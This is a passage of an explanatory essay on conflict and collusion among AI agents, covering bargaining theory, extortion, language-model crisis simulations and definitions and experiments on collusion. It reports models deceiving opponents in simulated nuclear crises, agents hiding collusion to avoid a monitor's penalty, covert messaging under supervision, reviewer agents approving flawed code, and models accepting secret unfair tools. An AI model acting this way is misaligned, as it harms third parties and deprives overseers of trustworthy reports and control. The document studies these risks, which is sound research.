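Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure. By the Pareto standard it is conflict, but the calculation suggests that even selfish agents could have avoided it with better foresight. The failure is also a reason to test agents under scarcity, since the same models looked safe when there was enough energy for everyone.

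### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues also tested four ways to change a game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. The agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that required payments for certain actions. Contracts and mediation worked best.

A contract or a mediator would solve the fraud filter problem. Suppose the four agents sign a contract under which any agent that keeps its units pays the other three a total of 7. Keeping them gains an agent 6, so it now loses 1, and contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. Alternatively, a mediator could promise to contribute everything on the agents' behalf if all four delegate their decision to it, and nothing otherwise. An agent that refuses to delegate then gets at most 10 instead of 16. Neither solution depends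 on the agents' goodwill, but someone must enforce the contract, and the agents must be able to trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

Repetition worked much less well when the agents' partners varied, which is a problem for agents that meet many strangers. Du and colleagues note that such an agent must be able to cooperate with partners that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit it, and that to learn this it must train with partners that behave in sufficiently varied ways.

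In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed that varied partners can also make selfish learners cooperate with each other. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players scored 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Each network learned only from its own reward. It played half of its games against another learning network and half against a simple program that cooperated with a fixed, randomly chosen probability for each outcome of the previous round. The network could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

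Networks trained in this way came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, the networks ended up defecting. The same happened when they kept the programs but told the networks at the start of each game whom they were playing. Further experiments suggest an explanation in three steps:

1. A network that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out during a game how its partner behaves and to adjust its own play accordingly.
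2. A second network can exploit this. Suppose it responds to defection with defection but otherwise cooperates in three rounds out of four. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.5 a round, which is still better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection, while the exploiter averages 1.25. When the researchers trained a new network against a fixed copy of the adaptive one, it learned to take the larger share in this way. With one of their two training methods, it earned about 1.25 a round.
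3. When two such exploiters play each other, each one's pressure makes the other cooperate more. Further training reinforces this until both cooperate most of the time.

Being open to exploitation eventually helped both sides in this case. If a network knows its partner's identity from the start, it doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game, so its partner has nothing to exploit and the process never begins.

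The last step is less reliable than the others. With the more standard of the two training methods, some pairs of exploiters moved towards cooperation and then returned to defecting. The networks also played a fixed number of rounds, which in theory gives them a reason to defect from the start. Weis and colleagues argue that networks this small treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, but a more capable agent might take advantage of the known ending. They suggest that the method could extend to large language models, which already adapt to what they read, but their experiments cover only small networks in a two-player game.

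Getting developers to adopt a remedy is also difficult. Hammond and colleagues warn that a remedy that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help when self-interested developers build their agents independently. The networks that learned to cooperate in this experiment didn't need generous goals, but they had all trained in the same varied mix. A developer whose agent will mostly meet fixed, unresponsive partners has little reason to train it to cooperate.

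### Laboratory games and deployed agents

These results may be weak evidence about agents in actual use. A deployed agent rarely receives a table of payoffs, and a real fish stock doesn't double every month. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that managing a real resource is far more complicated than their scenarios. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were not yet many mixed-motive interactions between AI systems, so researchers had few real cases to compare their results with.

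GovSim itself provides some of the best evidence for the objection. Its three scenarios have identical arithmetic, yet the models did better with fish than with sheep or factories. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fish are easier because the agents track only one quantity, while the pasture has both grass and sheep. If the result depends on the story, we can't assume that a survival rate measured on a simulated lake will apply to a real computing cluster.

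Deployed agents also differ from one another more than those in GovSim, where all five have the same role and rights. Newer studies vary the agents' rights, roles or connections. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the formal right to seize everything left in the pool. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) arranges five agents in a chain, a star or a tree.

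Yadav and colleagues reply that simple experiments probably understate the problem. Many of their agents failed even though they could communicate freely and had no competing incentives, so agents with limited communication and rival goals should do worse. This argument is convincing for teams that are supposed to share information, but less so for social dilemmas, because simple experiments also leave out arrangements that help. Firms can sign contracts, check their agents' bills and take each other to court, and experiments by Tewolde and colleagues suggest that such arrangements can matter a great deal.

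Laboratory games are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents will deplete a shared resource. They are better at showing what makes depletion more or less likely, because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. Some of these comparisons also give similar results when the details of the game change. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the parameters of their game and rewrote it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

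Operators can make similar comparisons with deployed agents. A company whose agents share a service that limits requests could lower the limit for a day and see whether the agents reduce their requests or compete for what is left.

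## Conflict through failed bargaining, threats and escalation

Agents can ruin a shared resource without negotiating over it, and agents that do negotiate can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war harms both sides, states would do better to agree on its likely result in advance and avoid fighting. He asked what could stop rational leaders from finding such an agreement. He noted that economists analyse lawsuits in the same way. Lawsuits are closer than wars to the disputes that firms might hand to AI agents.

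### The range of possible deals

Suppose two firms' agents dispute a patent worth 100. Firm A has a 60 per cent chance of winning in court, and a trial costs each firm 10. On average, a trial gives A 60 − 10 = 50 and B 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both firms, so a trial counts as conflict.

If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, the range runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ. Its width is the sum of the two costs, whatever the value of *p*. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize.

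Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that this could make fighting rational but finds it less convincing than his other explanations, because the sides can usually pay each other, add other issues to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts, but a lottery only works if the loser accepts the result.

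### Private information and reasons to lie

Negotiators may disagree about who would win a conflict. Suppose two firms' agents are dividing 100, and a conflict would cost each firm 10. If each agent puts its own side's chance of winning at 65 per cent, it expects 55 from the conflict and won't accept less, so no division satisfies both. At these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

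Fearon argues that this explanation is incomplete. Two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from something that only one of them knows. (If two language models read the same case file differently, Fearon would attribute that to limited rationality.) The agents could share what they know and settle, but according to Fearon they don't, because each side can gain by lying.

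Suppose A's agent makes one offer, which B can accept or refuse. Both agents know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning at trial, but only B knows what a trial would cost it. If the cost is 10, B will concede up to 70. If it is 30, B will concede up to 90. A's agent can demand 69, which B will accept in either case, or 89, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. If A's agent puts the probability of the higher cost at 60 per cent, and A would get an average of 50 from a trial, demanding 89 brings A an average of 0.6 × 89 + 0.4 × 50 = 73.4. That is more than 69, so the agent demands 89, and the firms go to trial four times in ten.

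A's agent could ask what a trial would cost B. But B would say 10 whether or not that was true, because A would lower its demand by 20 if it believed the answer. A would therefore learn nothing from asking. Fearon shows that in such a model, an announcement that carries no penalty for the speaker generally leaves both the demand and the risk of war unchanged.

A signal is convincing only if it carries a greater risk or loss than a weaker side would accept. For example, states mobilise troops, which creates a danger of war. A rational state may accept that danger because a safer signal would not be convincing.

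Even a side that could prove its strength may prefer to keep it secret. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew more about its own army than Russia did. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack to support that claim could have ruined the plan.

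*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the patent dispute, for example, A's agent makes the same demand every time, and whether a trial follows depends on a cost the agent can't see. Someone who investigated a single failed negotiation might therefore find no mistake by either agent.

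### How much private information costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that some of this loss is unavoidable. In their model, a seller and a potential buyer each know only their own value for an object, which reveals nothing about the other's. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so a sale would sometimes benefit both sides and sometimes not. If either side can walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining rules can ensure that a sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then.

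A seller who would accept a low price can pretend to need a high one, and a buyer who would pay a high price can pretend to be willing to pay only a low one. The rules must therefore let each of them earn at least as much by telling the truth. But if every worthwhile sale is to happen, these rewards for honesty add up to more than the sales are worth, as McAfee (2007) explains in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*.

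Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at some amount from 0 to 100 euros, with every amount equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 euros in total. A sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. No other rules would give the two sides a higher total gain on average.

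Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, give the average gain from trade when values lie between 0 and 1. It would be 1/6 if every worthwhile sale took place, but under the best possible rules it is 9/64, which is 15.6 per cent less. A sale would benefit both sides in half of all meetings but takes place in only 9 out of 32, so 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fall through, though the missed deals are small.

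A fixed price of 50 euros captures 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent under the best rules, and gives neither side a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls access to the market and wants the highest profit would allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 50 euros, which loses half of the possible gains. A company that runs the only marketplace for negotiating agents could have the same incentive.

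The theorem also makes the label "conflict" less informative. Each missed deal is off the Pareto frontier, because someone who knew both values could name a price that both sides would prefer to no sale. But no rules the agents could have adopted would have saved all of these deals.

### Promises that a side can't keep

Agents with no private information can still fail to agree if one of them can't commit to keeping a promise. Fearon's main example is a preventive war against a rising power. Suppose two states, A and B, share a revenue of 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 10 and gives the winner all the revenue that remains. B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but only 20 per cent next year, because A is growing stronger.

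If B fights now, it gets 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 on average. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. But next year A can cut B's share to 10, because fighting then would get B only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting is worth at most 110, so B attacks.

A deal that gave B 70 each year would be better for both. B would get 140, and A would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from a war. The deal fails because A can't credibly promise this year not to use its greater strength next year. B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than an attack by A. A could avoid the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Two firms in the same position could sign a long-term contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but states have no such court.

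An advantage for whoever strikes first can have the same effect. Suppose A has a 75 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 if it attacks first, but only 45 per cent if B does, which leaves B with a 55 per cent chance. If fighting costs each side 10, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45. Together they need 110, which is more than the whole prize. Fearon thinks that advantages this large are rare among states, and that smaller ones cause trouble mainly by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. Software agents that could disable each other within seconds might be an exception.

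### Different ideas of a fair split

Negotiators can fail to agree even when they have no secrets and a court will enforce their agreement. In the patent dispute, where a trial costs each firm 10, A's agent might want to share the savings from avoiding a trial equally. A would then get 60 and B 40, each 10 more than from a trial. B's agent might want to share the patent equally, at 50 each. Both firms would do at least as well under either division as in a trial. But if each agent insists on at least the share it would get under its own proposal, their demands add up to 110 when only 100 is available, and they end up in court.

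Agents may fail to reach a deal because they prefer different agreements, as in the Battle of the Sexes. Fearon's explanations don't include this problem. A purely selfish agent would give way if it were certain that the other wouldn't, but it may not be certain, and a developer might train an agent to reject terms it considers unfair. Agents from different developers could then clash even if both had reasonable standards of fairness. Hammond and colleagues list shared norms for choosing among possible equilibria as a direction for research on conflict.

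### Threats and extortion

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply. It is extortion when the agent demands something for holding back and would otherwise have no reason to cause the harm. Suppose an agent has obtained a firm's customer records and demands 20 to keep them private. If the agent published them, the firm would lose 50, and the agent would lose 5 because it would be easier to trace.

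If the firm refuses, publishing only loses the extortionist another 5. A firm that understands this can ignore the demand. The threat works only if the extortionist can commit to carrying it out, for example with a program that publishes the records automatically unless the money arrives. The firm then does better to pay 20 than to lose 50. But the firm could also commit itself, by making it impossible for its agent to pay. The payoffs are as follows, with the extortionist's first:

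| | Firm is free to pay | Firm has committed never to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortionist has made no commitment** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Extortionist has committed to publish** | 20, −20 | −5, −50 |

If the firm commits first and the extortionist knows it, the extortionist has nothing to gain from a threat. If the extortionist commits first, the firm pays. If each commits before learning what the other has done, they get the worst outcome in the table. A firm that expects more demands may also refuse to pay to discourage them, even if refusing leaves it 50 worse off now. Similarly, Fearon describes states that fight costly wars to avoid a reputation for giving in.

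Ordinary bargaining involves the same race to commit. If A's agent in the patent dispute irreversibly commits to accepting no less than 69, B's best option is to concede. But if B's agent has meanwhile committed to conceding no more than 51, they go to trial. Each agent gains by committing first, so each has a reason to commit before checking the facts. Hammond and colleagues list mistaken and overly rigid commitments among the risks of multi-agent AI, alongside threats and extortion. They suggest research on limiting agents' power to commit and on keeping humans involved in decisions.

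But limiting that power would also prevent useful promises, such as the one that could have stopped the war between the rising state and its rival. A better rule might let agents make commitments that take effect only when both sides agree, and restrict those an agent makes alone. That would permit the contracts that worked well in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, while blocking the program that publishes stolen records. The rule wouldn't protect a victim who signs a contract under some other threat.

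### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, in international crisis simulations. The models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated countries, while a separate model generated the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o1.

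Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises between three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these too. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told about the accident.

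The models tried to deceive each other without being told to, and signalled intentions they didn't carry out. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model made concessions or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

The bluffing fits Fearon's account of why states lie. But Payne also found that conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility. If lack of trust had been the main obstacle to settlement, credible signals should have helped. The models' unwillingness to concede seems to explain these results better.

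Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 per cent in games without a deadline to 33 per cent in games with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat, which a test without deadlines would have missed.

The simulation can't show how often such models would escalate in a real crisis. Each model played only 12 games against the others. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, which may have discouraged compromise. Payne had also described the leadership of one fictional state as tolerant of risk. Payne reports that a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States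 and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording the prompt for a simulated crisis, or just running it again, can change a model's decisions. The benchmark therefore repeats each scenario with the answers in random order and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, which helps to distinguish a stable tendency to escalate from a reaction to particular wording. It also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and puts models in charge of real countries.

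Models also differ in games with lower stakes. Payne describes an earlier study with Alloui-Cros that recorded nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them in hostile environments. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, researchers found that models negotiated impressively but also had a worrying tendency to deceive. A principal who wants an agent that can't be exploited may therefore end up with one that is more likely to start a conflict.

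### Could AI agents bargain better than people?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem holds even when both sides bargain as well as possible, so AI agents couldn't overcome it by negotiating more skillfully. They would have to change the conditions under which they bargain.

One way is to find more trading partners. A person selling a used machine might contact three buyers, while an agent could contact hundreds. McAfee notes that the loss per trader shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of buyers or sellers, whichever is smaller. Agents might also find combinations of payments and side issues that people would overlook. But more partners won't help with the patent, since only two firms have a claim to it.

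AI agents could also prove claims that people can only assert. Suppose B's agent can show A's agent reliable accounts of what a trial would cost B. If the cost is 10, B's agent shows the accounts and A demands 69. If B's agent shows nothing, A can infer that the cost is 30 and demand 89. B accepts either demand, so the firms never go to trial. This saves them 8 on average, because they avoid a joint cost of 20 in four cases out of ten. But A gets 7.6 of the 8 because it makes the only offer, so B has little reason to show its accounts.

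Some facts are also dangerous to disclose, like Japan's plan of attack. Two agents could submit such secrets to a sealed program they both trust, which would reveal only an estimate of who would win. Other facts leave no record to inspect, such as how much a buyer wants a painting or how long a firm's director would tolerate a lawsuit. The principal can also give its agent a false limit, which even an honest agent would then pass on.

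Readable code could make promises more credible. If A's agent can show that its program will offer B the same share next year, B has less reason to attack now. But B must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that A can't replace it. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency as research directions for commitment problems.

Reading a language model's code isn't enough to predict how it will behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* considers a case where two countries sign an arms control agreement but let their own AI models make decisions under it. It argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. One side could test a copy of the other's model, but if rewording a prompt can change the model's answer, the test may not predict its behaviour in a real crisis.

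Principals have their own reasons to refuse such tests. In the patent dispute, an opponent with a copy of A's agent could try one offer after another until it found the lowest the agent would accept. Readable code can also make threats more credible, because a victim who can inspect the program that will publish the victim's records knows the extortionist isn't bluffing.

Agents don't need to be readable to make credible promises about money. They can use a short program that holds a deposit and releases it on a fixed date, which is much easier to check than a language model. A firm that expects to be in a stronger position next year could deposit next year's payment now, so its partner wouldn't have to predict what the firm's agent will decide.

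## When cooperation between agents counts as collusion

Contracts, deposits and readable code help agents make and keep agreements. They work just as well for agreements that harm someone else. When two agents make such an agreement, the cooperation itself is the failure. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, which they define broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Other definitions are narrower, so the same behaviour can count as collusion under one definition and not under another.

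### What the definitions require

Hammond and colleagues describe collusion in the ordinary sense as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. Most classic examples also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the ordinary meaning of "collusion" into three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit at someone else's expense. They keep only the last part, because collusion does harm whether or not it is secret and they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

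Their formal definition compares two ways of playing the same game, *π* and *π*′, each of which specifies how every player behaves. Moving from *π* to *π*′ is weakly collusive if every member of a group of at least two colluders gains and every member of a separate group of victims loses:

*U*ʲ(*π*′) > *U*ʲ(*π*) for every colluder *j*, and *U*ⁱ(*π*′) < *U*ⁱ(*π*) for every victim *i*

Here *U* is a player's payoff. The move is strongly collusive if *π* and *π*′ are also both Nash equilibria.

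Weak collusion includes a lot of ordinary business. If two shops share a delivery van, cut their costs and win customers from a third shop, both gain and the third loses. Few people would call that collusion, especially if the customers pay less.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that this definition suits language models badly, because it requires a payoff for every agent and they doubt that language models have coherent preferences from which to derive one. They conclude that the definition depends on intention after all. That goes too far, because an analyst can use a payoff that the agent doesn't care about, such as its firm's profit. But sometimes no such payoff exists. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that coordinated in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and Rose and colleagues note that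 none of the agents ended up worse off or obviously better off.

They also object to labelling each agent as a colluder or a victim for a whole game, because agents can change roles. Suppose three agents play three rounds. In each round, two agents cooperate against the third, gaining 1 each while the third loses 3. If each agent is the victim once, each gains 2 and loses 3 over the game, for a net loss of 1. Comparing total payoffs would therefore identify no colluders, even though two agents exploited the third in every round.

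Rose and colleagues instead define a group as colluding if its members communicate and then all take harmful actions. An outside party, such as the company that runs the platform, decides which actions are harmful. Rose and colleagues say that agents that don't communicate are only coordinating.

Some definitions stay closer to the ordinary meaning of collusion. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* defines it as agents secretly coordinating to subvert the system's goals, departing from the designer's rules and benefiting at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses almost the same wording but adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent, and that many forms of AI collusion may be lawful. At the other extreme, *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* says an agent colludes whenever interacting with other agents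 causes it to depart from its assigned role.

| Definition | Secrecy | Intent | Agreement or communication | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in three parts | Required | Required | Agreement | To others |
| Hammond and colleagues | No | No | No | Cooperation must be unwanted |
| Foxabbott and colleagues, weak | No | No | No | Victims' payoffs fall |
| Foxabbott and colleagues, strong | No | No | No, but both ways of playing must be equilibria | Victims' payoffs fall |
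| Rose and colleagues | No | No | Communication | As an outside party defines it |
| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) | Required | An aim to subvert the system's goals | Coordination, with or without messages | To others |
| *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* | No | No | Interaction | No, leaving the assigned role is enough |

### Why intent is hard to apply

Investigators of human collusion can look for a plan in emails or question the people involved. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. A simple trading program has nothing that resembles a plan. A language model can write down its reasons, but the written account may be missing or misleading.

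Rose and colleagues analysed an experiment in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the set-up stopped the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes accepted the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents put collusive reasoning into words in only 2 of those 229, according to the language model that judged the transcripts. They may have been doing each other a favour or may just have been careless, and Rose and colleagues say further analysis is needed to tell which.

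Agents can have a reason to hide their cooperation even without any desire to deceive. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) explains this by comparing rewards. If two agents each receive a reward of 10 for behaving normally and 13 for colluding, but lose 5 if a monitor catches them, then open collusion yields 8 each, normal behaviour yields 10 and hidden collusion yields 13. Training that rewards higher scores will favour hidden collusion, and a badly specified objective is enough to start this process.

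In this example, the agents act secretly because of the penalty, and the victims lose the same amount whether or not the agents are secretive. This supports leaving secrecy out of the definition of collusion. Hammond and colleagues report experiments in which language models exchanged covert messages under supervision, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't prove that agents haven't communicated covertly.

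The choice of definition also affects which remedies seem relevant. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes leniency and whistleblowing among the measures that human institutions use against collusion. Both are less useful against agents that never made an agreement, because there is no agreement for anyone to report.

### Sellers that never exchange a message

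Suppose the two kettle shops' agents both start at a price of 26 and gradually raise it to 30 without messaging each other. Each shop's profit rises and every buyer loses, so the change is weakly collusive.

Whether it is strongly collusive depends on how much the shops value future profit. If they set prices only once, high prices are not an equilibrium. But suppose they set prices repeatedly, and each would return to 26 permanently if the other undercut it. A shop that undercuts then gains 220 once and loses 140 in every later round. High prices are an equilibrium if each shop values profit in the next round at about 61 per cent or more of profit now.

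The three-part definition doesn't cover this case, because the shops have no agreement and their prices are public. Reid and colleagues do count it as tacit collusion, which they describe as each agent observing the others' prices and working out for itself that competing aggressively doesn't pay. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* also recognises tacit collusion, including coordination that arises from shared incentives, but it requires secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with public prices.

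Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition can include the shops. This makes the communication requirement very easy to meet. Suppose the wholesale price of kettles rises by 4 and both shops independently pass on the increase. They have seen each other's prices, and their customers pay more. If a regulator had classified every price of 30 as harmful, the shops would meet the definition even though neither had responded to the other.

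A stricter version of the definition avoids this mistake by requiring the communication to cause the harmful action. Rose and colleagues don't use it in practice, because testing for a cause means replaying events without the communication, which an observer can't always do. Foxabbott and colleagues avoid the mistake by comparing two ways of playing the same game, so both prices have to be judged at the same wholesale cost.

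### Agents that share a harmful goal

Most definitions of collusion concern agents that are tempted to compete with each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can also collude when their interests are complementary, because they may be jointly misaligned, meaning that their shared goal differs from what people want them to do. One example is the coder and the reviewer that both aim only to get the code approved.

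If we include the owner as a player, approving flawed code is weakly collusive compared with rejecting it, since both agents gain and the owner loses. But it isn't strongly collusive if the reviewer alone decides, because the reviewer gains by approving the code and honest reviewing is therefore not an equilibrium. The strong definition thus leaves out agents that never had a reason to behave well, which may be the ones an owner should worry about most.

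A small change in the rules reverses this conclusion, even though the agents' goals are just as harmful. Suppose two reviewers must both approve the code, and both want it approved. If each expects the other to reject it, neither gains by approving it alone, so both rejecting it is an equilibrium. Both approving it is also an equilibrium, and moving from the first to the second is strongly collusive.

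Agents with the same goal may not need to communicate. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause instead of a message. For example, two copies of one model might approve the same flawed code without seeing each other's verdicts, because they learned the same bad habit in training. By the definition Rose and colleagues use, this isn't collusion. Under the broad definition, it depends on whether acting alike for the same reason counts as cooperation. If neither agent takes the other into account, it seems clearer to call it a shared fault.

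### Contestants that stop competing

Two agents in a constant-sum contest cannot increase their combined payoff by cooperating. If cooperation benefits both, the description of the contest must have left out someone else's payoff.

Suppose two agents play a match for a prize of 100, and each has an even chance of winning. They could agree in advance who will win and share the prize, but they would still get 50 each on average. Now suppose that other people bet on the match. By fixing the result and betting on it themselves, the agents can take 40 from the other bettors:

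| | Agent A | Agent B | Other bettors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest match, on average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed match | 70 | 70 | −40 | 100 |

The game is still constant-sum across all players, but the two agents' combined payoff is no longer fixed. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires at least two colluders and at least one victim, so collusion is impossible in a game with only two players.

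The same applies to safety methods that rely on competition between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods such as adversarial training, in which one system searches for another's weaknesses, may fail if the systems learn to collude. The party left out of this cooperation is the developer, who relies on the result. The systems may gain by going easy on each other if both would rather avoid the effort, or if both would prefer the developer not to find a flaw.

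When more than two agents compete, some can team up against the rest. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether language models would choose to do so in two four-player games. Liar's Bar is a purely competitive card game in which players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players compete to collect apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

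The researchers offered an agent a tool, either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints for the pair. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without a penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed. Small models received each offer 500 times and larger ones 100 times.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but their refusal depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel in 58 per cent of cases and the hints in 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in every case and the hints in 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were also sensitive to the wording. When the offer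 explicitly raised ethical concerns, the larger models in the main test accepted it no more than 16 per cent of the time.

These reversals are another reason to be careful about inferring intent, because a model's stated reasons may describe its response to one prompt without revealing a stable aim. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that a tool was unfair and accepted it for the strategic benefit, which looks like a deliberate choice. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, however, its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, although it still always accepted the channel.

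Acceptance also isn't the same as collusion. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints, and Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. The offer of the channel also appeared to come from the game's designer, so an agent might reasonably have thought the rules allowed it. Removing the reference to the designer made a difference for some models, and GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100 to 52 per cent.

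Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims in 31 per cent of cases, down from 98 per cent, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and their scores levelled off while the allies kept earning. These results meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, since the allies gained and the others lost. The evidence from the hints is weaker, because in Liar's Bar the hints included an instruction to the allies not to challenge each other.

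### A group that favours itself within a team

Agents can also form an alliance inside a team that is supposed to share one goal. Suppose four agents would normally earn 10 each, for a total of 40. Two of them arrange the work so that they earn 13 each and the other two earn 7 each. This is weakly collusive, but the total is still 40, so an owner who looked only at the total would see no problem. If the other two earned 5 each instead, the total would fall to 36 and the owner would lose as well.

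*Colosseum* measures both kinds of effect. Under its main definition, a group is collusive if its choices lower the team's result by at least a chosen amount, Δ, compared with normal operation. This alone would also count two agents that lowered the result by accident, so the researchers also measure who benefits. They calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. The group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own.

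In the experiments, teams of language models scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or arranged hospital patient transfers. The agents first discussed the work and then acted. In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves, and compared them with teams that had only a public channel. In a second version, they told the two agents to maximise their own combined reward. A language model also rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

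| Out of 19 models | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

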